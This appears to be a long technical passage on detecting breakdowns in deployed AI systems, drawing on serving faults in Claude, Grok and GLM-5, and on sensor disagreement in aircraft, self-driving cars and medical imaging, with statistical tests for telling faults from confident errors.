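The faults in Claude models were much harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed traffic raised that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others had none.

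The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare in the context. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. With certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until August, when engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault appeared or disappeared with changes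 in unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and it gives several reasons why these missed the faults. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still get full marks. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. Such complaints are weak evidence on their own, and Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that they often turn out to be unfounded.

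Anthropic later developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added tests for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

### Reports from 2026

Claude Code got worse again in the spring of 2026, this time because of changes to the product rather than a fault in the model or its servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and another added an instruction to keep answers short, which broader evaluations later linked to a 3% drop in performance. The third was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it keep deleting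 reasoning on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive because it could no longer see why it had made its earlier choices. This third change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

Only the deletion bug comes close to a breakdown as defined here, because it changed the model's inputs throughout the affected sessions. The lower reasoning setting was a deliberate trade-off that users disliked.

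In August 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced gibberish as obvious as ChatGPT's. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* repeats a report that one user asked for a PDF and got a reply beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". TechCrunch, which first reported the problem, could not reproduce it. The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) says that xAI called the problem a temporary bug and has since fixed it, but gives no technical cause.

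The Chinese developer Zhipu AI found a signal for detecting this kind of failure as it happened. Users of its GLM-5 models had reported garbled text and repetition in long programming tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's account, engineers could reproduce the problem only by simulating heavy load, and even then it appeared in only 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. The main cause was a timing conflict in the memory that stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

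The signal came from speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a draft mechanism that needs little compute propose several tokens at a time for the main model to accept or reject. Very low acceptance accompanied garbled text, and abnormally high acceptance accompanied repetition. Zhipu therefore set its system to stop generating if the average accepted length fell below 1.4 after 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate rose above 0.96. Both thresholds use disagreement between the draft and the main model to detect breakdowns. The summary gives no false alarm rate, and a healthy model writing very predictable text, such as standard code, may also accept nearly every proposal.

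Many serving faults degrade a model's output without turning it into gibberish. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, collected 90 errors in two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, that degraded output without any error message. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid but scored worse on benchmarks. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model did nearly 30% worse on a reasoning test under vLLM than under other software. Asked for the total cost of a food order, it worked through the sum in fluent steps and arrived at $100 instead of $29. A reader who saw only the $100 would probably have taken it for an ordinary mistake. Developers took three months to find the cause, a wrong setting. It limited how far back in the text every layer could draw information from, when only five out of every six layers should have had that limit.

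### What uncertainty signals would have shown

None of these accounts reports entropy, semantic entropy or a second model's scores for the affected answers, so the table gives inferences based on how each fault worked.

| Fault | Entropy of the output | Repeated answers | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, wrong tokens | Probably high once nonsense fills the context, but unreliable if the faulty kernels also calculated the probabilities | Different nonsense each time | Very low probabilities for the text |
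| Claude, misrouting | Perhaps little change | May agree if they all go to the same wrong server | More disagreement on average, but no clear sign in one answer |
| Claude, corrupted output | Low at the corrupted token | Mostly agree, with stray characters in some | Very low probability for a few tokens |
| Claude, compiler fault | Low or moderate | May switch between right and wrong | Low probability for a wrong answer |
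| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Perhaps little change | May agree | Has the same gap if it receives the same shortened history |

The corrupted output could have looked very confident. If the fault gave a Thai token a probability of 0.95 and another token had the remaining 0.05, the entropy would be only 0.20 nats. A second model might give the Thai token a probability of one in a million, but averaged over a 200-token answer, that single token raises cross-model perplexity by only about 7%. A monitor that checked the least probable token in each answer would be more likely to find it.

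The compiler fault could turn a right answer into what looks like a confident error. Suppose a working model gives 1941, the right answer, a probability of 0.90, 1942 a probability of 0.08 and 1939 a probability of 0.02. If the software drops 1941 and rescales the rest, 1942 has a probability of 0.80 and 1939 has 0.20. The entropy is 0.38 nats before the fault and 0.50 nats afterwards, so an alarm set at 1 nat would not go off either way. If the fault affected every repeated answer, most would be 1942, even though the weights give 1941 the highest probability.

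Comparing the same probabilities with how often the system chooses each token could reveal this fault. At a temperature of 1, with no other restrictions on sampling, a healthy system should choose tokens with a probability of 0.90 about 900 times in 1,000. If the fault drops 5% of those selections, the expected count falls to 855, almost five standard deviations lower. This check works only if the system records the probabilities before the faulty step. It would not flag a confident error, because a model that gives 1942 a probability of 0.90 and chooses it 90% of the time would pass.

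### Why a repetition loop looks confident

Repetition, one symptom of breakdown, tends to lower entropy. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the probability of a repeated sentence rises almost monotonically with each repetition. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's input raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Once a loop is running, the model therefore assigns a high probability to each token that continues it, and new samples drawn from that point will nearly always continue it too.

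Speech models show a similar effect. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time. The word that dominated a loop had usually started to become more frequent before the loop began. When the word "purple" was inserted into a conversation where it had not occurred, the models used it more often over the next 20 seconds, and more insertions led to more repeats. A monitor could therefore watch for a word that is becoming more frequent instead of waiting for a complete loop.

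A loop does not prove that the system has a fault. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models, especially smaller ones, fall back on repetition when they are uncertain about the next token. If so, entropy might be high just before the loop and low inside it, and the average entropy over the whole answer could miss the uncertainty that started the loop. To tell ignorance from a serving fault, the operator can run the same prompt on a system known to work.

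### Questions with known answers

An operator can test the whole system by regularly sending it questions with known answers and recording the pass rate. This measures the damage directly, whether or not the broken system seems confident. The questions have to take the same route as users' requests, because a test on a separate, healthy server would miss a routing error. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, written after complaints about its programming tool Codex, describes extra evaluations across combinations of clusters and hardware, and a plan for all employees to use the same setup as customers.

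The main difficulty is that a fault affecting few requests barely changes the overall pass rate. Suppose a healthy system passes 90% of the questions, and a fault cuts this to 50% on the requests it affects. If it affects a share a of the requests, the overall pass rate becomes:

p₁ = 0.9 − 0.4a

The number of questions needed to detect the change is approximately:

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

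p₀ is the healthy pass rate, 0.9, which the operator knows from long experience. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fault (the test's power). The shares in the table are real figures for Claude's routing error, including its peak of 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service, but the drop in pass rate from 90% to 50% is invented.

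| Share of requests affected | Overall pass rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 83.6% | about 200 |
| 0.8% | 89.7% | about 70,000 |
| 0.18% | 89.9% | about 1.4 million |

A test of a few hundred questions would probably have detected a fault like this at its peak on 31 August, but not in the three weeks before the traffic change. The number of questions needed depends on the square of the change in pass rate, so when the share of affected requests is 20 times smaller, the test needs about 350 times as many questions.

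Testing groups of servers separately can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose the affected 0.8% of requests all go to one of 125 equal groups. The operator sends ten questions to each group, 1,250 in total, and investigates any group that fails four or more. This test has an 83% chance of catching the faulty group and a 1.3% chance of flagging any given healthy one. Each round would flag one or two healthy groups on average, and another ten questions to each would clear most of them. The method only works for faults concentrated in particular servers. For Claude's routing error, the operator would also have had to send ordinary short requests to the long-context servers.

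### Recomputing outputs on a reference system

A more sensitive check is to recompute a sample of real outputs on a trusted reference system. The operator can give the reference system the prompt and the text that the live system produced, then compare the two systems' probabilities at every token. This works better than comparing two freshly generated answers, because sampling is random and, as Khatri's experiments showed, rounding differences alone can change the text.

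This comparison separates a confident error from many breakdowns. If the weights give 1942 a probability of about 0.90, a healthy reference copy will give it the same probability. A corrupted Thai token would have a high probability on the live system but a tiny one on the reference copy. For the compiler fault, the probabilities might match before the faulty step, so the operator would also need to check which tokens the live system chose.

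If recomputing a request always showed whether the fault had affected it, a sample would need to include only one affected request to detect the fault. For an 80% chance of including one, the operator would have to sample ten requests if the fault affects 16% of them, about 200 if it affects 0.8%, and about 900 if it affects 0.18%. The figure of 200 compares with 70,000 test questions. A real check would need more requests, because some affected answers will look normal and some unaffected ones will differ slightly when recomputed. Privacy rules may also restrict which conversations the operator can recompute.

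The hard part is deciding how large a difference is abnormal. Gu and colleagues compare the live system's calculations with a high-precision version from the reference system, then divide the difference by the reference system's rounding error. If rounding normally shifts a result by 0.010 and the live system is off by 0.012, the ratio is 1.2. In their tests, the ratio was well below 1.5 for working components and between 3.1 and 1,093 for faulty ones.

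The tool Ekka applies this ratio to each component and looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high. On 17 real errors, its first diagnosis was right 80% of the time, at a cost of about $30 each. Ekka starts from a prompt that already shows the problem, so someone must detect a fault before Ekka can locate it.

Recomputation misses faults that occur before the input reaches the model. If the software has deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, the reference system receives the same shortened history and gives matching probabilities. To detect that bug, the operator would have to rebuild the input from the original conversation. The probabilities would also match if the reference system ran the same faulty code.

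### Detecting a change over time

An operator who tests every day can combine the results instead of judging each day alone. The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up how far the number of failures exceeds a reference value:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + fₜ − k)

Here fₜ is the number of failures on day t, k is the reference value and S starts at 0. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. Days with fewer than k failures lower S, but never below zero, so a long run of them cannot build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm.

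Suppose the operator sends 50 questions a day. A healthy system fails 5 on average, and a fault that affects 16% of requests raises this to 8.2. The operator sets k at 6.6, halfway between the two averages, and h at 7.

| Day after the fault begins | Failures | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 9 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 8 | 8.0 |

The alarm sounds on the fifth day. No single day's result would have been convincing, since a healthy system fails nine or more of 50 questions about 6% of the time. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a fault, and operators can choose a threshold by running the rule on records from healthy periods. The rule still has the sample-size problem. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the expected number of failures rises only from 5 to 5.16 a day, which is still below k, so the sum would tend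 to stay near zero. A lower k would make the rule more sensitive to such a small change, but the rule would then need many more questions to keep false alarms rare.

The problem began roughly when the sum last rose from zero, and the operator can compare that date with a record of recent software changes. When complaints about Claude rose sharply on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change in how it distributed traffic.

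## How is disagreement used in vehicles, aircraft and medicine?

Engineers used disagreement between instruments as a warning sign long before language models existed. An Airbus A320, for example, has three vanes that measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The flight control computers compare the three readings and reject one that differs too much from the rest. This works well when one sensor fails, but it can go wrong when two share a fault, as can a majority vote among language models that share an error.

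### Voting among sensors

BFU (2015), an interim report by Germany's air accident investigators, describes the voting rule on the A321, a longer version of the A320. The computers take the mean of the three readings and reject any sensor that is further from it than a set threshold. Suppose two sensors both read a and the third reads b:

mean = (2a + b) / 3

distance of each agreeing sensor from the mean = |b − a| / 3

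distance of the third sensor from the mean = 2|b − a| / 3

When two of three sensors give the same reading, the third is always twice as far from the mean as each of them, so it is the first to cross the threshold. With readings of 4°, 4° and 10°, the mean is 6° and the distances are 2°, 2° and 4°. A threshold of 3° (an invented figure) would reject the 10° reading even if it were the only correct one.

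The third sensor also has little influence before the computers reject it. As long as they accept the first two, they use only those two in their later calculations.

### Two frozen sensors at Perpignan

On 27 November 2008, an A320 on a flight to check its systems at the end of a lease crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, explains that angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet. The crew later lost control while testing the protections meant to prevent a stall.

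Albright (2016) reproduces many of the findings from the BEA's final report. Three days before the flight, somebody rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors, and water got into two of them. The water froze during the cruise and locked them at 4.2° and 3.8°, which are normal cruising angles. The sensors stopped at almost the same time and angle, and the monitoring system did not warn the crew.

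About 40 minutes later, the crew slowed the aircraft and waited for the protections to activate, but they never did because the two frozen sensors still gave a cruising angle. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report, the third sensor triggered the stall warning at 99 knots, 62 seconds before the recordings end, so that sensor was working at that point.

If the aircraft followed the rule that the BFU describes, its computers would have relied on the two frozen sensors rather than the working one. But the sensors were only part of the cause. The crew had no training for this kind of flight, improvised the test, and carried it out far below the altitude in Airbus's manual.

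The aircraft did produce one useful sign of disagreement, but the crew missed it. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel used. In steady flight, lift equals weight, and at a given angle of attack lift is proportional to the square of the speed. If the measured angle is stuck and the aircraft slows from 200 to 150 knots with the same flap setting and air density, the first estimate falls to (150/200)², or 56%, of its earlier value, while the second barely changes. The two estimates differed, so a cockpit display showed the message "CHECK GW" (for gross weight). Comparing two different kinds of measurement revealed a fault that comparing similar sensors had not.

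### When the alarm blames the working sensor

The incident in the BFU's report happened on 5 November 2014, on an A321 that had just left Bilbao, Spain, with 109 people on board. Sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5° during the climb. The angle at which the stall protection activates gets smaller as an aircraft flies faster, and it had fallen to 4.2° when the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The protection activated at once and pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was not close to a stall. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute, and the crew levelled off about 4,000 feet lower. At Perpignan, the same kind of fault had stopped the protection from working when the aircraft needed it.

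About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected the data from sensor 3, the only one that worked. A fault message for that sensor also appeared. Technicians on the ground first suggested turning off its air data unit, which made no difference. After looking at the readings themselves, they suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. For almost an hour, the crew had needed to pull back continuously on the control stick to stay level. They turned off the second unit, which disabled the protection, and landed safely.

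The system detected a real disagreement but identified the wrong sensor as faulty. Finding the faulty sensor takes evidence beyond the disagreement itself, as does finding which of two language models gave the wrong date.

An estimate from other instruments can supply that evidence. With the wings level and no vertical wind:

angle of attack ≈ pitch − flight path angle

Pitch is the angle of the nose above the horizon, and the flight path angle is the angle of climb, which is negative in a descent. At one point in the 2014 descent, the pitch was −3.5° and the aircraft was losing 4,000 feet per minute. If its true airspeed was about 430 knots, the flight path angle was about −5.3°, so the angle of attack (pitch minus flight path angle) was roughly 1.8°. The difference from the frozen value of 4.5° would have been strong evidence against sensors 1 and 2. Another clue is a reading that stays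 constant while the aircraft's speed and pitch change.

Even when the computers correctly reject bad data, the pilots still have to fly the aircraft. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice crystals blocked the tubes used to measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system responded as designed by rejecting the unreliable data, disengaging the autopilot and switching to a mode with fewer protections.

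The wording of an alert can also affect what a crew does. An alert about disagreeing air data included the line "RISK OF UNDUE STALL WARN", and the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, raised the risk that crews might wrongly dismiss a stall warning because of it. According to a response the ATSB published, the line was to be removed because the cases it described were not realistic in service. Crews who traced the alert to the angle-of-attack sensors would then rely on the stall warning, which was correct at Perpignan.

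### Changing classifications in the Tempe crash

Disagreement can also occur over time, when one system gives different answers about the same object. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The table is based on the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

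| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
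| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman in time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each change of classification also made it discard her earlier positions when it predicted her path. Estimating a velocity requires positions from at least two times:

predicted position = current position + velocity × time

Without a history, the system usually treated her as stationary. If the classification stayed the same for long enough, the system predicted a path again, but it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. In neither case did it predict that she would cross in front of the car.

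The car still had room to stop while the classifications were changing. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its deceleration at up to 5 m/s³. From 44.6 mph, stopping within these limits takes about 42 metres. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and still had almost 50 metres left at 2.6 seconds.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the collision required harder braking than it allowed. As designed, it then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The operator had been looking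 down towards a mobile phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

In the terms used for language models, this was closer to ignorance than to breakdown. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip and followed its design, which did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Restarting it would not have helped. It also did not keep giving the same wrong answer, as it would in a confident error. Each classification could still have had high confidence, but the accident report does not give those values.

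A monitor could have counted the changes in classification and slowed the vehicle when the count was high. But the classification of distant objects at night may often change harmlessly, so the false alarm rate would need testing.

Uber later changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassification and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because the software differed in several ways, the simulation does not show how much keeping her earlier positions would have helped on its own.

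### A monitor based on the effort of staying safe

Most collision monitors use distance and speed. *Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) tested a signal based on the conflict between the task and the safety constraints in a car's controller. Every 0.05 seconds, the controller plans the next 22 steps by finding the path that scores best on its task while keeping a safe distance from each obstacle. The calculation also produces a multiplier for each safety constraint, which measures how much the score would improve if that constraint were relaxed slightly.

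A simple case of braking straight towards an obstacle shows what the multiplier λ measures:

a_safe = (2 / Δt²) × (γ × margin − v × Δt)

λ = max(0, a_task − a_safe)

Here a_task is the acceleration the task requires, a_safe is the highest acceleration the safety constraint allows, and v is the speed. The margin is the distance left before the car gets too close, Δt is 0.05 seconds, and γ, which is 0.35, limits how quickly the car may use up the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.4 metres and the task requires a constant speed, so a_task is 0. At 3 m/s, a_safe is −8 m/s², so the car has to brake and λ is 8. At 1 m/s, a_safe is positive, so the car can keep its speed and λ is 0.

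The full signal adds up the multipliers for every obstacle i and future step k:

stress = Σ 0.95ᵏ × λᵢₖ × Δb

Later steps get less weight, and the constant Δb sets the scale. The alarm sounds when stress rises far enough above its level at the start of the run.

Chahine and colleagues compared this alarm with 15 detectors based on distance and speed, in 2,000 simulated scenarios with six other cars. They set the thresholds on separate scenarios, allowing false alarms in up to 10% of the harmless ones. In the test, 309 collisions were still avoidable by braking after the first moment. The stress alarm came in time for 213 of them (69%), and at least one of the other detectors came in time for 146 (47%). Together, the two approaches caught 231 (75%) in time, but using both could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 20% if their false alarms never overlapped.

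For 85 collisions, only the stress alarm came in time. The researchers reran these scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided 82 of the collisions. They have not yet run the control, in which the car brakes just as hard at times when no alarm has sounded. Without it, we don't know how much of the benefit came from the alarm's timing and how much from braking at all.

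In a test where another car cut in, the stress signal reflected whether the test car could escape, which distance alone does not measure. In each of six pairs of scenes, the other car moved in exactly the same way relative to the test car, but the neighbouring lane was open in one scene and blocked in the other. Stress stayed at 0 when the test car could escape into that lane and rose to about 14 when it could not.

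The signal was fairly robust to changes in the car's mass, tyre grip and motor power, but much less so to bad sensor data.

| Sensor data | Avoidable collisions | Only the stress alarm in time | Only the other detectors in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 309 | 85 | 18 |
| Delayed by 100 milliseconds | 969 | 192 | 169 |
| Delayed, noisy and sometimes missing | 1,066 | 181 | 308 |

With the worst data, the other detectors made more unique catches than the stress alarm. The stress signal also takes about a second to build up. In a test at an intersection, it gave no advance warning of a car crossing faster than about 2 m/s, while the distance-based detectors gave about four seconds of warning.

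These results all come from a simulated car at one-tenth scale, among cars that moved at constant speed and did not react. The experiment also tested a working controller in difficult traffic, so the alarm gives little indication of whether the controller has broken down. When the controller can't find a valid solution, it produces no multipliers, so the monitor repeats the last valid value. Repeated failures could therefore keep the signal low, much as ice kept the A320's sensors at a normal cruising angle. A separate alarm for failed calculations would detect these failures.

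### Overlap between medical outlines

In medical imaging, segmentation means marking which pixels of a scan belong to an organ or tumour. A hospital can run several networks on the same scan and measure how well their outlines agree. The usual measure is the Dice score:

overlap = 2 × (pixels in both outlines) / (pixels in the first + pixels in the second)

If two networks each mark 100 pixels and share 90 of them, the overlap is 0.90. If one marks 100 and the other 60, with 40 in common, the overlap is 0.50. An ensemble of five networks has ten pairs, and averaging their overlaps gives one score for the scan. This score compares whole outlines, unlike the entropy-based measure of disagreement used for classifiers.

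Low overlap guarantees that something is wrong, provided the scan has one true outline. We can turn an overlap D into a distance:

distance = 1 − D / (2 − D)

This is the share of all marked pixels that lie inside only one of the two outlines. An overlap of 0.50 gives a distance of 2/3. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so the two networks' distances from the true outline must add up to at least 2/3. At least one network is therefore 1/3 or more away from the true outline, so its overlap with that outline is 0.80 or less.

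High overlap among the networks does not guarantee that they are right. Suppose a patient has two tumours of 100 pixels each, and all five networks mark the first perfectly but miss the second. Their overlap with one another is 1.00, but their overlap with the true tumour area is 2 × 100 / (100 + 200), or 0.67. Their overlap with one another would also be high if they all marked the same harmless cyst as a tumour, so the score would not reveal that error either.

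Small tumours can cause the opposite problem. Moving a 10-by-10-pixel square outline sideways by one pixel gives an overlap of 0.90 with its old position, but the same move gives a 3-by-3-pixel square an overlap of 0.67. A single alarm threshold would therefore flag small tumours more often than large ones, even when the networks' outlines differ by the same distance.

The hospital could look for a breakdown by tracking the average overlap across many patients. A scanner fault that blurred every image might lower the average. But if a software fault flipped every image from left to right, the networks might still agree closely, and all of them would mark the wrong side of the body.

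### When a system's assumptions no longer hold

Medical advice can also become wrong because it is out of date. Wetzk (2026), in *Epi-Logic*, describes a hypothetical clinical assistant that answers a question about a drug for a patient with heart failure and depression using an old guideline that lacks a newer warning. The answer is fluent and consistent, so repeated sampling might show no disagreement. A monitor that checks publication records could still find that a newer guideline has replaced the old one.

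Epi-Logic, a proposal for monitors of this kind, starts from a written description of the assumptions under which an AI agent works, including what the agent should observe and when the assumptions apply. Wetzk uses "dissonance" to mean evidence that those assumptions no longer hold, and "noise" to mean variation that a working system should produce. "Dissonance" has a different meaning in subjective logic.

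Wetzk suggests that a deviation may indicate dissonance if it persists, appears in several independent measures at once, exceeds a set tolerance, or is sudden and large. Tests are still needed in each field to show which signs work and at what thresholds.

Both persistence and joint occurrence have drawbacks. Waiting to see whether a sign persists takes time, and at 43 mph the Tempe car travelled about 19 metres during its one-second delay. Joint occurrence is useful only if the measures are independent. At Perpignan, for example, the two frozen sensors agreed because they had the same fault. Wetzk partly addresses this by requiring at least one source of information that the monitored agent neither produces nor passes on.

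Epi-Logic proposes a score that is a weighted average of seven measures, including how much the agent's answers vary when it repeats a task. Proof that the agent used outdated information triggers a warning regardless of the score, because averaging could hide it. If this proof were an eighth measure with equal weight, and it scored 1 while the other seven scored 0.1, the average would be only 0.21, too low to trigger an alarm set at 0.5. Epi-Logic also adds up small deviations over time, using the same cumulative-sum rule that can detect a gradual rise in a language model's failures.

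Epi-Logic is so far only conceptual. Wetzk sets out eight hypotheses and ways to test them but reports no experiments. One hypothesis is that the signals appear before the quality of the agent's answers visibly falls.

### What regulators have asked for

Aviation regulators responded to the frozen sensors with rules for particular aircraft. According to the BFU, Europe's aviation safety agency made an emergency procedure mandatory for the A320 family in December 2014. The crew turns off two of the three air data units if frozen sensors wrongly activate the stall protection. A US Department of Transportation directive requires flight control software that better detects blocked sensors, including several at once. Another directive from the department followed a flight on which all the angle-of-attack sensors became blocked during the climb. It requires an emergency procedure and gives operators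 the option of replacing the sensors' mounting plates. A hardware change may help more than a better voting rule when every sensor has the same fault.

Road vehicles had much looser rules when the NTSB reported in November 2019. The US road safety regulator had set no mandatory standards for automated driving systems or automatic emergency braking. Its guidance listed 12 safety topics, including object detection, a safe fallback and data recording. Developers could describe their approach in a voluntary report, which the regulator did not have to approve. The NTSB criticised this guidance for offering no way to evaluate an automated driving system.

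Wetzk points to two relevant duties for AI systems classed as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. Article 12 requires automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime, and Article 14 requires effective human oversight. Neither prescribes a particular technical method, so a developer could comply without measuring disagreement.

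## What evidence would justify relying on such a signal?

An operator who shuts down a system because of an alarm assumes that the system has broken down and isn't just wrong. To justify that assumption, the operator needs evidence of how the signal behaves in each case. The more similar the signal is in the two cases, the less reliably any alarm rule can distinguish them.

### The lowest possible error

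Suppose tests have shown how often a signal is low, medium or high when a working system makes a confident error (distribution P) and when the system has broken down (distribution Q).

| Signal level | Confident error (P) | Breakdown (Q) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The total variation distance measures how far apart the distributions are:

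TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over the signal levels x. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no level occurs in both states. In the table it is 0.20. If the two states are equally likely, the lowest average error of any rule based on this signal is:

lowest error = (1 − TV(P, Q)) / 2

The best rule assigns each signal level to the state in which that level is more common. Here it classifies a low signal as a confident error and a high signal as a breakdown. A medium signal is equally common in both states, so either choice gives the same average error. If the rule classifies a medium signal as a confident error, it gets 10% of the confident errors and 70% of the breakdowns wrong. The average of the two is 40%, not much better than the 50% of a coin toss.

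More sophisticated processing of the same signal can't reduce the error below this limit. That requires more information, which an operator can get by combining many outputs, because a breakdown affects many inputs. Suppose a healthy system gives a high signal on 10% of its outputs and a broken one on 30%. For a single output, the lowest possible error is again 0.40. If the operator instead looks at 50 independent outputs and calls the system broken when ten or more have a high signal, the rule wrongly flags about 2.5% of healthy systems and misses about 4% of broken ones.

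The formula also assumes that the states are equally likely. If confident errors are 20 times as common as breakdowns, a signal level must be more than 20 times as likely in a breakdown as in a confident error before "breakdown" is the better guess. The highest ratio in the table is 3, so never reporting a breakdown would produce the fewest mistakes. An operator might still accept more mistakes to catch some breakdowns, because missing one could do far more harm than a false alarm.

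### What an AUROC leaves untested

Most researchers have compared correct outputs with incorrect ones. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, treat hallucination detection as a statistical hypothesis test, but the hypotheses are about whether an output is a hallucination, not whether the model is broken. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies how to choose alarm thresholds for image classifiers, and counts a monitor as good if it rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones. That is a sensible goal, but a monitor can achieve it without distinguishing the causes of errors.

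An alarm can be good at detecting wrong outputs without distinguishing breakdowns from confident errors. Suppose it goes off for 80% of wrong outputs, whatever their cause, and for 10% of right ones. Its AUROC is 0.85 for detecting wrong outputs (counting ties as half) but 0.5 for separating breakdowns from confident errors. Now suppose another alarm goes off for every output from a breakdown and for nothing else, and breakdowns cause 5% of wrong outputs. Its AUROC for detecting wrong outputs is only 0.525, so a researcher who looked at that figure alone would probably discard it, even though it detects breakdowns perfectly.

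### A test that would separate the states

A suitable test needs outputs from all four states, with labels that do not depend on the signal being tested.

| State | How to obtain examples | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Introduce faults deliberately | The fault changes behaviour on many inputs |
| Confident error | Collect wrong answers that a healthy copy gives with high confidence | The measure of confidence is not the signal under test |
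| Ignorance | Ask a healthy copy about events after its training data end | Neither the question nor a search tool supplies the answer |
| Correct output | Collect right answers from the healthy copy | The questions cover the same subjects and difficulty |

In fault injection, researchers deliberately introduce faults, often by flipping bits in a model's weights or calculations. But the best-documented breakdowns of deployed language models came from software, so a realistic test would also include wrong settings in the serving program, a sampling step that drops likely tokens, and inputs with missing text.

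An injected fault may not cause a breakdown. In the bit-flip experiments by Huang and colleagues, later calculations often corrected faults in a model's early and middle layers, while faults in the last three or four layers reduced accuracy more. Researchers should therefore measure what each fault does before labelling its outputs. Measuring accuracy alone may not be enough, since one of the models sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault.

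Huang and colleagues also turned off random sampling, so any difference between a faulty run and a clean one had to come from the fault. A test of semantic entropy has to leave sampling on, so researchers would need to run each question many times on both the healthy and the faulty system to separate the effect of the fault from ordinary variation. Using the same questions for both prevents a monitor from scoring well just because one set was harder.

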